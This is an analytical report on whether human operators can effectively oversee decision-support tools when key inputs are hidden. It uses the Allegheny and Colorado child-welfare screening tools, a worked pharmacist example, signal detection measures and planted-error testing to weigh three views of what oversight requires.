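# Human oversight of automated decision support when key inputs are hidden from the operator

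## What the operator sees, what is hidden, and what oversight means

Decision support is software that gives a recommendation, a score or an alert to a person who then formally makes the decision. Hospitals, banks, airlines, police forces and welfare offices use it. The person who receives the output, such as a pilot, clinician or caseworker, is the operator. The operator's job, usually called human oversight, is to watch the output, judge it, and step in when it is wrong. Many of these systems show the operator a conclusion but not the data behind it or how uncertain it is. Researchers in aviation and nuclear power have studied people in this position for decades. Lawmakers have taken up the subject more recently, and rules such as the European Union's AI Act now require human oversight of high-risk systems.

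### A score of 17

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which hotline reports of suspected child abuse and neglect go to an investigator. Since August 2016, a statistical tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county Department of Human Services' own description, describes the tool as supporting professional judgment, not replacing it. A hypothetical screener sees a score of 17 but no information about how the tool produced it.

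*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the first version produced the number. Two models ran for every child named in a report. One estimated the probability that the child would be placed outside the home, and the other estimated the probability that someone would report the child again. The software sorted each probability into one of twenty equal-sized bands and displayed the highest band that any child reached on either model. So 17 means that, on at least one model, at least one child scored above roughly 80% of the records used to set the bands.

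A score of 17 out of 20 can correspond to a probability far below 85%. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that on a similar tool in Colorado, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance that the child would enter foster care within two years, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. A 17 would fall somewhere between, so most children who received it would stay at home. The Colorado screen displayed the probability in its bottom-left corner, but the teams who used it seem to have discussed only the score.

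In Allegheny, a threshold also determines whether the screener sees a number. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), when a household with a child under 16 scores 18 to 20, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of the score, and the software defaults to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. The highest number she can see for such a household is 17, and a small error in the data could be the only reason the household received a 17 rather than the high-risk label and the default investigation.

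The screener might notice if the 17 were wrong, because she has the caller's account and can open the county's records on the family. If the account is mild and the records are nearly empty, 17 will look odd. In a survey reported in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), 72% of screeners thought a score seemed inaccurate occasionally, and a further 11% a moderate amount of the time. But a score seems inaccurate when it disagrees with the screener's impression, and the survey cannot show whether the score or the impression was wrong. If a wrong score agreed with her impression, she would have no reason to question it.

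While the tool included a re-referral model, the screener also could not tell from the display which model had produced the score she saw. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), a methodology report from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, gives an example with two children. The older scores 12 on the placement model and 15 on the re-referral model, and the younger scores 7 and 11. The screen shows 15, although the family's highest score for placement outside the home, the outcome closest to serious abuse, is 12. The county later dropped the re-referral model because a high score on it could reflect something other than serious abuse and neglect.

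It is also hard to say what makes a score "wrong". De-Arteaga and her co-authors distinguish diagnostic tasks, where the truth already exists and someone could in principle find it, from prognostic tasks, where it lies in the future. Screening is prognostic. If a child scores 17 and is still at home two years later, that does not show the score was mistaken, just as a dry day does not refute a forecast of a 30% chance of rain. At the time of screening, an operator might notice only that the system used false data or left out something that matters, both of which are faults in the inputs.

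### Four things an interface can hide

In this report, a decisive input is a variable whose true value, if known, would change whether the operator should follow the recommendation. A hidden input is a variable that the operator's interface does not show, whether or not the system uses it. Interfaces hide inputs from operators in four ways, which we treat separately because fixing one can leave the others in place.

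In the simplest case, the screen omits the values of the inputs. A screener may know that the tool counts earlier reports about a family but not see whether tonight's count was two or eleven. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) calls this a "runtime-value gap", meaning that people know which dimension matters but not where the current case falls on it. The paper distinguishes this gap from general uncertainty about a model. The gap is one missing fact about one case, and a person could often find it.

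An interface can also conceal which variables the system uses. Kawakami and colleagues interviewed Allegheny's screeners for a 2022 study, summarised in the county's 2024 review, and found that the screeners did not know what data went into the score or how the tool weighted them. Some reran the tool with slightly altered data to see what would change the score. One asked the researcher to explain the system. Colorado's workers knew the kinds of input, but under an agreement between the designers and the county, they were not told which of several hundred candidate variables the final model retained. Without this knowledge, an operator cannot tell whether the score already reflects a fact in front of her. If she learns of a parent's arrest and raises her estimate, she may be counting the arrest twice. If she wrongly assumes the score includes it, the arrest is not counted at all.

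In other cases, **the system lacks a variable or has miscalculated it**. For a period after the Allegheny tool launched, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, and the tool computed its scores from them. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that most of the displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones, but some were not. A false zero is hard to notice because zero is also a normal value. The model receives the same input for a family with no criminal record as for a family whose criminal record failed to load, and the screen shows a normal score for both. The researchers could see the fault because they compared the original values with values recalculated later over many referrals, whereas a screener deals with one referral at a time.

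A variable can also be absent by design. The Colorado tool does not use the current allegation, because the text of incoming reports never reaches the state servers on which the model runs. A child with no history in the records and a clear allegation of sexual abuse could therefore get a low score, although state law requires an investigation. Colorado's trainers used this example to teach workers not to decide on the score alone, and the teams heard the allegation read out before anyone looked up the score. The allegation was independent information, meaning something the operator knows about the case that the system does not use. These workers also knew that the system did not use it, and knowing this was perhaps more useful than knowing the allegation itself.

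Last, the interface can hide **the uncertainty of the output**. A 14% probability expresses uncertainty about a child's future, which is lost when the screen shows only a band number. The estimate itself is also uncertain. Most of the Colorado model's predictive power comes from a household's past contact with child protection, yet 29% of the children in the trial had no such family history. A middling score based on years of records looks the same on the screen as one based on little more than demographics. Grimon and Mills report an AUC of 0.76 for the model as a whole, which means that if one picks at random a child who was later removed and a child who was not, the model ranks the first higher about three times in four. This figure reveals little about how reliable the score is for a particular referral. In the period that De-Arteaga and her co-authors studied, Allegheny's tool accounted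 for uncertainty in one crude way, by withholding the score when it had too little information, which left 7.5% of referrals without one.

If the county had tried to fix its display before anyone knew about the false zeros, a published list of variables would not have exposed them. A confidence figure computed from the same bad data might well have looked reassuring. A printout of the values would have exposed the false zeros if a screener had compared it with the records, but it would not have helped with a variable the model never had.

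### Overrides, automation bias and complacency

An override is an operator's decision to depart from the recommendation. It is a false override if the recommendation was correct. The number of overrides alone is weak evidence of the quality of oversight. An early study that the county cites found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the "mandatory" investigations triggered by the tool's highest scores. The supervisors may have judged those cases carefully or simply distrusted the tool, and telling which would require knowing how the overridden cases turned out.

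Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. An operator makes a commission error when she acts on a wrong recommendation, such as sending an investigator to a family because the screen shows a score of 17, although the caller's account and the file both suggest low risk. She makes an omission error when she fails to act because the system gave no warning, such as closing a report because its score is low when its details should have worried her. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard a tool after seeing it err, and it produces false overrides. De-Arteaga and her colleagues note that studies of automation bias have mostly used diagnostic tasks, such as detecting faults in a cockpit, while studies of algorithm aversion have mostly used forecasts of what people will do. Findings from one setting may not apply to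 the other.

Their definition of automation bias requires that the operator follow the tool *despite available information* that would show it to be wrong, information she failed to notice or consider. If a screener follows a score built on a false zero, and nothing in the call or in the records she can open contradicts it, she has made an error, but it is hard to call it bias because she had nothing to weigh against the score. A count of wrong decisions would not distinguish her from a colleague who had the contradicting record open and ignored it. Training might help the colleague, but the first screener needs access to the record.

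Complacency means that the operator checks the system, or the data behind it, less often than its reliability warrants. It concerns how she distributes her attention over time, whereas automation bias concerns what she does with a cue when she decides. A screener who has stopped opening family files because the scores usually look right is complacent even on a day when every score is correct. One who reads the file, finds that it contradicts the score and follows the score anyway has monitored well enough but weighed the evidence badly. The two problems often occur together, and either can lead to an omission error. But an operator can be complacent only if there is something to monitor. If the interface and the records offer no means of verification, meaning no data that could confirm or refute a recommendation, a lack of checking is not evidence about her diligence.

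### What counts as oversight

*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* objects that the common instruction to "keep a human in the loop" does not specify a task. Sending "complex cases" to a person does not establish what that person should resolve. Two recent attempts at a definition go further.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, takes human oversight to mean the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). It calls oversight *meaningful* when the involvement improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality, which requires that the operator have the power and position to monitor in substance. It calls oversight *effective* when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, by preventing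 or reducing harm, promoting fairness and making decisions better and more accountable. Both definitions include better decisions, but "meaningful" seems to focus on the operator's situation and "effective" on results. The EDPS also warns that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person signs off. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

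Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, start from risk. They define oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task sufficiently. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. The measure of effectiveness is whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. This can happen in three ways, each more demanding than the one before:

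- *Handover*: the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. In Allegheny, a referral that came without a score was a handover of sorts. The screener knew that she was on her own.
- *Error detection*: the person identifies inadequate output and decides whether to override it. Success depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether this person is capable of detecting them, and whether the available interventions work.
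- *Synergy*: the person intervenes on wrong outputs and relies on right ones, up to the point where the two together perform better than either alone. False overrides count against the operator here, because the harm that her own interventions cause goes into the sum.

Hidden inputs affect these grades differently. Handover can work even if the operator sees none of the inputs, as long as she can see that the system has failed. Error detection requires some sign of the error to reach her, from the screen or elsewhere. Gaube and colleagues list the availability of information among the preconditions of monitoring, and observe that monitoring suffers when relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. Synergy requires the operator to recognize both good and bad outputs, which she cannot do through general suspicion of the tool.

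The same framework separates real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which developers or analysts watch the system over many cases and repair it. The false zeros in Allegheny were much easier to find through systemic oversight. That is a reason to have both kinds, but systemic oversight does not help the family whose report a screener is reading now, and the decision in that case counts as a human one because the screener signs it.

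### Explanation, and three views of oversight

An operator can understand how a model works and still not know that it lacked a key fact. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) observes that most research on interfaces has concentrated on giving users a sufficient understanding of the AI system, whereas oversight at run-time also involves spotting failures and intervening. The Colorado model is a form of logistic regression, a weighted sum of variables turned into a probability, and its designers could print out the weights. But even a perfect explanation of a child's score would list the household's past contacts and omit today's allegation, because the model never received it. Conversely, a screener could catch a false zero in a model that nobody can explain, if the screen showed her the zero and she had the file. Gaube and colleagues add that explanations and transparency,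 even where available, do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention.

There are three competing views of what the operator needs. The first is that oversight requires access to the decisive inputs. This view draws on an argument that *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises. It says that effective oversight depends, among other things, on epistemic access, the operator's ability to know enough about the system, its output and the situation to judge whether to intervene. The second view is that an operator with independent information can correct a system she cannot see into, and its best-known evidence is the behaviour of Allegheny's screeners during the fault. The third view is that showing operators more will not make them good overseers, because the belief that people can effectively oversee algorithms at all is "an uninterrogated assumption",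 a phrase of Green's quoted in *Humanwashing* (2026).

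## The case that oversight requires access to the decisive inputs

An operator who cannot see what makes a recommendation wrong has little reason to reject it. People who think oversight requires access to the decisive inputs therefore argue that, without that access, the operator rejects good recommendations as readily as bad ones, and that it is unfair to blame her for the errors she lets through.

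### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and ask when a person can achieve it. They propose four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient:

- *Causal power*: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. An admissions officer who can disregard the software's ranking has causal power. Someone with a broken stop button has only a "pseudo-option".
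- *Epistemic access*: she knows, among other things, what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, she lacks self-control in this sense.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk. The paper's counterexample is a racist who oversees university admissions and overturns the high rankings of people of colour.

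Sterz and colleagues use a table to match common design features to the four conditions. Options to intervene contribute only to causal power, while explanations of the system and readable inputs and outputs contribute to epistemic access. An operator who has only an override button can therefore reject any recommendation but has no way of knowing which one to reject.

Even the operator's causal power may be weaker than it looks. The EDPS observes that operators may avoid overriding a recommendation for fear of the consequences if it later proves correct. Sterz and colleagues add that an operator who must file a report after each override may let a recommendation stand if she has no good explanation to give. An operator who cannot see the inputs will often have only a vague suspicion, which is hard to write up.

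None of this shows that the operator must see the decisive inputs. Sterz and colleagues treat epistemic access as a matter of degree and allow that the operator may be ignorant of parts of her situation as long as she knows enough to achieve her objectives. A sceptic could argue that long experience with the system is enough. To answer this, supporters of the view need to show that some errors are impossible to catch without the missing input, however experienced or careful the operator is.

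### What an override can depend on

The informational argument tries to show this. It concerns a class of errors that a hidden input causes, and it runs in four steps:

1. The operator decides on the basis of what the interface shows and her independent information about the case. Her decisions may also vary with mood or fatigue, but these have nothing to do with whether the recommendation is wrong.
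2. Any override rule, whether she follows a written policy or her intuition, is therefore a rule about combinations of display and independent information. For each combination *x*, she overrides with some probability *r(x)*.
3. Suppose the errors are statistically independent of both, so that each combination is exactly as common among these wrong recommendations as among right ones.
4. Then she overrides the same share of the wrong recommendations as of the right ones.

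The last step follows from writing out the two rates, where Σ means adding up over all combinations:

P(override | wrong) = Σ *r(x)* · P(*x* | wrong)

P(override | right) = Σ *r(x)* · P(*x* | right)

If P(*x* | wrong) equals P(*x* | right) for every *x*, the two sums are equal whatever *r* is. Training, motivation and seniority can change *r*, but no *r* separates the two groups, so on these errors an expert with thirty years' experience does no better than someone who overrides at random.

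The independence in step 3 has to be joint, meaning that it must hold for all the operator's information taken together. Suppose a child-welfare screener's display shows two earlier reports about a family, but the caller mentions eleven. Either number would be normal from its source, but the mismatch suggests an error. The argument applies only where no such comparison would expose the error.

Published accounts of oversight come close to this argument, though they do not usually state the independence assumption. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a search for cues, in which the overseer accumulates evidence until it justifies stepping in. Training and a clearer layout can help her notice and interpret only the cues that reach her. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that people cannot reliably catch errors by AI agents, which are programs that carry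 out multi-step tasks, if they review only the outputs. *The AI Act in a law enforcement context*, an article on software that transcribes police interviews, quotes the view that human intuition may detect only "obvious failures or outliers". Such errors make the output itself look unusual, so the independence assumption does not hold for them.

In a related argument, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) hold in *Position* that a person cannot meaningfully override a plan she no longer understands. They worry that people who hand their reasoning to software gradually lose the ability to check it, and they propose keeping operators able to reconstruct the reasoning themselves. This would not solve the problem of hidden inputs, because a pharmacist who can calculate every dose by hand will still get the dose wrong if she relies on an out-of-date kidney test.

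### Hits, false alarms and d′

Signal detection theory describes how people decide, from noisy evidence, whether something is present, such as a disease on a medical test. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight by treating an error in the system's output as the signal. It distinguishes *sensitivity*, how well a person can detect errors, from *response bias*, the person's tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive.

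When an operator overrides a wrong recommendation, she scores a hit, and when she accepts one, a miss. A false override is a false alarm, and accepting a correct recommendation is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that she overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right ones that she overrides. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), combines the two:

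d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations. WISE's *Signal Detection*, a university tutorial, explains d′ as a measure of how well an observer can tell cases with a signal from cases without one. An operator who overrides 75% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones has a d′ of about 2.3. An operator who overrides both at the same rate, whether 5% or 60%, has a d′ of 0.

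In these terms, the informational argument is that d′ is 0 for any class of errors that is independent of what the operator sees and knows. Her response bias can still change. If a manager urges her to be more sceptical, her override rates for wrong and right recommendations will rise together. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, simple measures of accuracy often mix sensitivity with bias, which is why researchers calculate them separately.

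### A thousand recommendations

In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacist reviews 1,000 recommendations from dosing software. The software recommends either a standard or a reduced dose, depending mainly on how well the patient's kidneys work. It is wrong in 100 cases. In 20 of these, the cause is visible on her screen, such as an adult's weight entered as 7 kg. In the other 80, the software has used an out-of-date kidney test, and the screen shows neither the result nor its date. The pharmacist works away from the wards and knows only what the screen shows about each patient. The 80 errors are spread evenly across ages, drugs and wards, so nothing on the screen helps her identify them.

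She catches 15 of the 20 visible errors. She also overrides 5% of the other 980 recommendations, perhaps because a dose strikes her as high. In doing so, she catches 4 of the 80 hidden errors and wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 correct recommendations. In total, she overrides 64 of the 1,000 recommendations (6.4%) and catches 19 errors.

Although that rate looks healthy, because she is clearly neither approving everything nor overriding the software too often, the net effect of her work is 19 − 45 = −26 if a false override does as much harm as a wrong recommendation that stands. Patients would have done better by 26 cases if she had accepted every recommendation. Her d′ is about 2.3 for the visible errors and 0 for the hidden ones. Pooling all 100 errors gives about 0.8, which doesn't reflect her performance on either kind.

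Now suppose the hospital adds the kidney result and its date to the screen. She checks them half the time and, when there is an error, recognises it in 90% of those checks. She checks 40 of the 80 cases and catches 36. She also catches about 2 of the remaining 44 because she overrides 5% of everything else. With the 15 visible errors, she now catches about 53. If she still makes 45 false overrides, the net effect is about +8.

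| The pharmacist's situation | Override rate | Errors caught | False overrides | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input hidden, as described | 6.4% | 19 | 45 | −26 |
| Input hidden, 64 overrides chosen at random | 6.4% | 6 | 58 | −51 |
| Input hidden, overrides only the visible errors she catches | 1.5% | 15 | 0 | +15 |
| Input shown, checked half the time | 9.8% | 53 | 45 | +8 |

The example supports disclosure, but less strongly than the change from −26 to +8 suggests. A pharmacist who overrode only the visible errors would reach +15 without seeing the kidney results, so much of the harm in the example comes from stray overrides. Disclosure would help this pharmacist too, since she could then catch 51 errors instead of 15.

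The result also depends on how often she checks, which would have to be measured. If she checked fewer than about 38% of cases, the net effect would still be negative. A fuller screen might also prompt more false overrides, because an old test date can appear beside a correct dose. If her false override rate rose from 5% to 6%, the net effect would fall back to about zero.

The example also simplifies by treating a false override and an uncaught error as equally harmful. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, a study of software that recognises pills, notes that a false alarm in dispensing may cause only a minor disruption, while a miss could lead to a dispensing error. If an uncaught error does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false override, our pharmacist does some good even with the input hidden.

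Most of that benefit comes from catching the visible errors. Of her other 49 overrides, 4 are right, or about 8%, which is no better than picking at random. These overrides are worthwhile only if an uncaught error is more than about 11 times as harmful as a false override. If it is, she should override every recommendation of this kind, because she cannot tell which are wrong, and the hospital should question whether to use the software.

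Asking the operator to be more sceptical would make matters worse if a false override does as much harm as a missed error. Suppose she starts to override 20% of the recommendations that have no visible error. She will catch 16 of the 80 hidden errors but override 180 correct recommendations. Even if she also catches all 20 visible errors, she will make 144 more false overrides than she catches errors.

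### Testing with planted errors

The pharmacists in the first two rows of the table have the same override rate, although one catches three times as many errors as the other. The restrained pharmacist does better than both, but an auditor might take her 1.5% override rate for rubber-stamping. An auditor cannot detect these differences from override rates because the log does not record which recommendations were wrong.

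To measure how well an operator tells wrong recommendations from right ones, a tester can mix recommendations known to be wrong with others known to be right and compare how often the operator overrides each kind. The planted errors must resemble the real ones. If the tester plants only mistyped weights, our pharmacist will catch about 75% of them and seem excellent. If the tester plants out-of-date kidney tests, the pharmacist will catch about 5%, which is also how often she overrides correct recommendations.

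Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast this kind of testing with checklists. A checklist might ask whether the overseer knows she tends to trust the system too much, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. Our pharmacist could pass every item. Empirical tests would measure whether overseers detect and override faulty outputs. The paper acknowledges that such tests are expensive, that results from one setting may not carry over to another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them. It suggests using them where a checklist leaves doubt.

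*Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to log reviewers' decisions and the considerations behind them. It also lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which the organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes a planted-error experiment with 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students and 30 practising physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The researchers reported that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, and then made its advice steadily worse. The advice was right in 90% of the first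 ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten, and none of the last ten.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have scored 90% by accepting all the advice, so their false overrides must have outnumbered the errors they caught, as the pharmacist's did. In the last block, all the advice was wrong, and they departed from it 58% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show that they could tell wrong advice from correct advice, because the block contained no correct advice for comparison. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported noticing that the system had become less reliable, rising to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly about changes.

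This experiment is a good argument for planted errors but weak evidence that access solves the problem. Participants had access to the decisive input, since they could replay each recording as often as they liked. Half of them even had to classify the sound before they saw the advice, and this did not improve their performance overall. Access to the input may be necessary for catching such errors, but it was not sufficient here.

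Operators' confidence in an output cannot replace testing it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct code, visible failures or silent defects. Those who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. A suitable check could have produced evidence of these defects, whereas the pharmacist has nothing on her screen to check.

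Planting errors is harder when the recommendation is a forecast, because nobody knows at the time whether it is wrong. A tester can still corrupt an input, for example by taking a closed child-welfare case, setting the number of earlier reports to zero, recalculating the score and seeing whether a screener notices. This would measure how well screeners detect faulty data, but not whether they can improve on the forecast. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that a tester who wants to plant unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness, because otherwise there is no agreement on which outputs are errors.

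### Blame for errors the operator could not see

On this view, access also matters for moral responsibility. Sterz and colleagues define a person as morally responsible for an aspect of the world if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. On their account, an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions, so an operator who lacks epistemic access is neither responsible nor effective. By this definition, our pharmacist was not morally responsible for letting 76 of the 80 hidden errors through.

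She may well get the blame, because her name is on the order. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the human nearest to an automated system protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame for a failure she had little control over. Lin and colleagues similarly describe the human in the loop as someone who can be blamed but cannot govern the system. The EDPS warns organisations not to use a human's involvement to deflect accountability for what the system decides.

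Even if the pharmacist is not responsible, someone else may be. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility for the same risk. A hospital manager who knew that the software was using old kidney tests and could have had it repaired meets the conditions for responsibility that the pharmacist does not. Sterz and colleagues caution against treating their definition as a legal one, since legal definitions of responsibility vary.

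The definition is weak because it depends only on whether the operator had the knowledge, not on whether she should have obtained it. If the kidney result were one click away and the pharmacist never clicked, she would still lack epistemic access. Read strictly, the definition would excuse her, though most people would not. The argument from blame is therefore strongest when the operator could not have found the input with reasonable effort, and much weaker when the input was off the screen but easy to find.

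### Where the argument fails

The informational argument assumes that the error is unrelated to anything the operator sees or knows, which is often false. Suppose our pharmacist telephones the wards and learns which patients have recently become much more ill. They include 40 of the 80 patients with out-of-date tests and 45 of the 900 whose recommendations are correct. If she overrides the recommendations for all these patients and for the 15 visible errors, she catches 55 errors and makes 45 false overrides, a net effect of +10. That is slightly better than when she had the kidney results on her screen, although the hospital has not changed the display. Her d′ for the hidden errors has risen from 0 to about 1.6.

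The operator needs some information that tends to differ between wrong recommendations and right ones, but it does not follow that oversight always requires the decisive input itself. The input is one source of such information. A warning that the kidney test is more than a month old might serve nearly as well, even if the screen did not show the result. The operator's own knowledge of the case might serve too, and the behaviour of Allegheny's screeners during the fault in their tool suggests that it sometimes does.

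According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO advised that reviewers should have access to information that the AI system does not consider, because otherwise they tend to rely on its output. In its recruitment example, software might count an applicant's years of experience while a human reviewer assesses skills that an application form cannot capture.

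But extra information helps only with related errors. If the software has recorded ten years of experience as one, a reviewer who finds the applicant unusually skilled has a reason to doubt the record. The reviewer's assessment of her skills will not reveal the mistake if the software rejected her because it misread the expiry date of her work permit.

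## The case that operators can correct a system they cannot see into

A screener who takes a call about a child hears things that no database holds, such as a new allegation or repeated changes in the caller's story. On the second view of oversight, this knowledge makes her useful. The software condenses records that she has no time to read, and she can add what the records lack without seeing how the software reached its score. The economists Grimon and Mills similarly write that people may retain more information than an algorithm has and may care about things other than accuracy, such as equity.

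If operators can correct a system they cannot see into, they should reject wrong recommendations more often than correct ones, even when nothing on the screen indicates which are wrong. Testing this requires a list of the wrong recommendations, which Allegheny County's false zeros accidentally provided.

### Allegheny's screeners during the fault

De-Arteaga and colleagues had two scores for each referral. The *shown score* appeared on the screener's screen. The *assessed score* is what the same model gives when run on corrected data, and the researchers calculated it afterwards. Their records run from January 2015 to December 2017 and include months before and after the tool's launch. They excluded reports that the county must investigate regardless of the screener's judgment, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse, and reports about families already under investigation. That left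 11,802 referrals in which a screener saw a score and could decide whether the county should investigate.

Screeners either send a referral to an investigator (screen it in) or close it without an investigation (screen it out). In those years, the tool labelled referrals with the highest placement scores "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to screen one out.

Screeners used the tool. They screened in about 45% of referrals both before and after it was introduced, probably because the agency investigates as many families as it has staff for, but they chose different families. The screen-in rate rose from 58% to 71% among referrals that a properly working tool would have labeled mandatory, and fell among referrals with low and moderate scores.

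But screeners did not rely on the shown score alone. Among referrals with a shown score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose assessed score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They also screened in around 30% of referrals with the very lowest shown scores, but hardly any with the very lowest assessed scores.

Screeners corrected scores less when they were too high. They were no more sceptical of these scores than of accurate ones, except in the highest band. They screened in 66% of all referrals that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it wrongly. The supervisor's approval and the fear of closing a case on a child who later comes to harm may each explain some of this caution.

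These rates allow a rough estimate of d′, which measures how well an operator tells wrong outputs from right ones. For shown scores of 11 to 15, the estimate is a little under 0.8. For the mandatory label, screeners rejected 43% of the wrong labels and 34% of all labels, so they rejected slightly fewer than 34% of the correct ones. That puts d′ above 0.24, and at about 0.3 if one label in five was wrong. According to the informational argument, d′ should be 0 when errors are unrelated to anything the operator knows. Both estimates are higher than that, so the screeners evidently knew something relevant, but both are far below the 2.3 of the hypothetical pharmacist looking at mistyped weights.

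The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. After a referral is screened in, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to open a case. Among investigated referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency opened cases for more than half of those whose scores were understated, compared with 15% of the rest.

Screeners could have produced these results without noticing that any score was wrong. A screener who ignored the score and judged each family on the call and the file would also have investigated more of the riskier families, and her decisions would also have matched the assessed score better than the faulty one. De-Arteaga and her co-authors think that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its input values, which suggests that workers did not detect it. Whether a screener caught the error or just worked around it makes no difference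 to the family being screened, but it matters to the county because working around a fault case by case doesn't fix it.

The assessed score is also an imperfect benchmark. It differs from the shown score partly because of the false zeros and partly because information about a family, such as who is identified as the perpetrator, can change as a case develops. The researchers expect these changes to have affected the scores less than the false zeros did. But if an investigation adds information that raises the recalculated score, the families that screeners chose to investigate would look in hindsight as if the tool had underrated them, and part of the gap between 60% and 30% would be an artefact.

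One result gives this worry some support. Screeners investigated about the same share of referrals that deserved the mandatory label whatever the screen showed, even when the shown placement score was more than 12 points too low. Yet the tool's arrival had raised the investigation rate for such referrals from 58% to 71%. If the label caused that rise, the rate for referrals that lost the label because of the fault should have fallen back towards 58%. Chance could explain why it did not, since most shown scores were close to correct and large understatements must have been rare.

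### Whether the inputs were hidden

De-Arteaga and colleagues give two main reasons for the screeners' success. Throughout the fault, screeners could look up a family's correct child-welfare history in the county's administrative data system, even when the tool's copy was wrong. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022) describes a social worker who reads the report, then has to scroll past it and click a button to see the family's risk score on a red, yellow and green thermometer.

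The tool's display hid the inputs, but screeners could find the decisive ones in the county's records. If they made their corrections from what the caller said, they used independent information, and the second view is right about them. If they used the records, they had the decisive inputs, as the first view requires. The researchers could not tell which happened, because they had the screeners' decisions but no record of what each screener had looked at. A better test of the second view would use screeners who had the call and the score but no access to the records.

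The researchers also see a risk in listing the input values beside the score. A score shown alone gives a conscientious screener a reason to read the original records. If the values had been listed too, screeners might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records, and they would then probably have missed more of the children whose scores were too low. This is a conjecture, but if it is correct, more disclosure is not always safer.

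If their other explanation, experience, is right, corrections may become rarer as experienced workers leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less-experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool was introduced. That is fine when the scores are right, but during a fault like Allegheny's, the newer workers would presumably have made fewer corrections, and child-welfare agencies have high staff turnover. The paper recommends that agencies preserve institutional knowledge when they introduce such tools.

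### Later evidence on screeners, and the tool today

If screeners had relied on the tool's score alone, their results should have become more alike. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) looked at 11 screeners who had handled many referrals both before and after the tool was introduced. It found no significant change in how consistent they were with one another in accuracy or workload. The sample is small, but the result fits with screeners continuing to use their own judgment.

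Evidence from Colorado suggests a less favourable view of this independence. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When their decision differed from the score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to history and particular risk factors and lacked context. They were unlikely to change a decision to match a score.

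The complaint about context is true of these tools, and the second view makes the same argument. But a worker can make that complaint whenever she disagrees with a score, whether or not she knows anything that would justify the disagreement, and Eiermann and colleagues describe the caseworkers as *rationalizing* the differences. The study's finding about middling scores also bears on Allegheny. If Allegheny's screeners treated scores of 11 to 15 in the same way, the gap between 60% and 30% measures how well they judged risk unaided and is weak evidence of how they handle a recommendation they take seriously. The mandatory label is a better test of that, and the gap there was much smaller.

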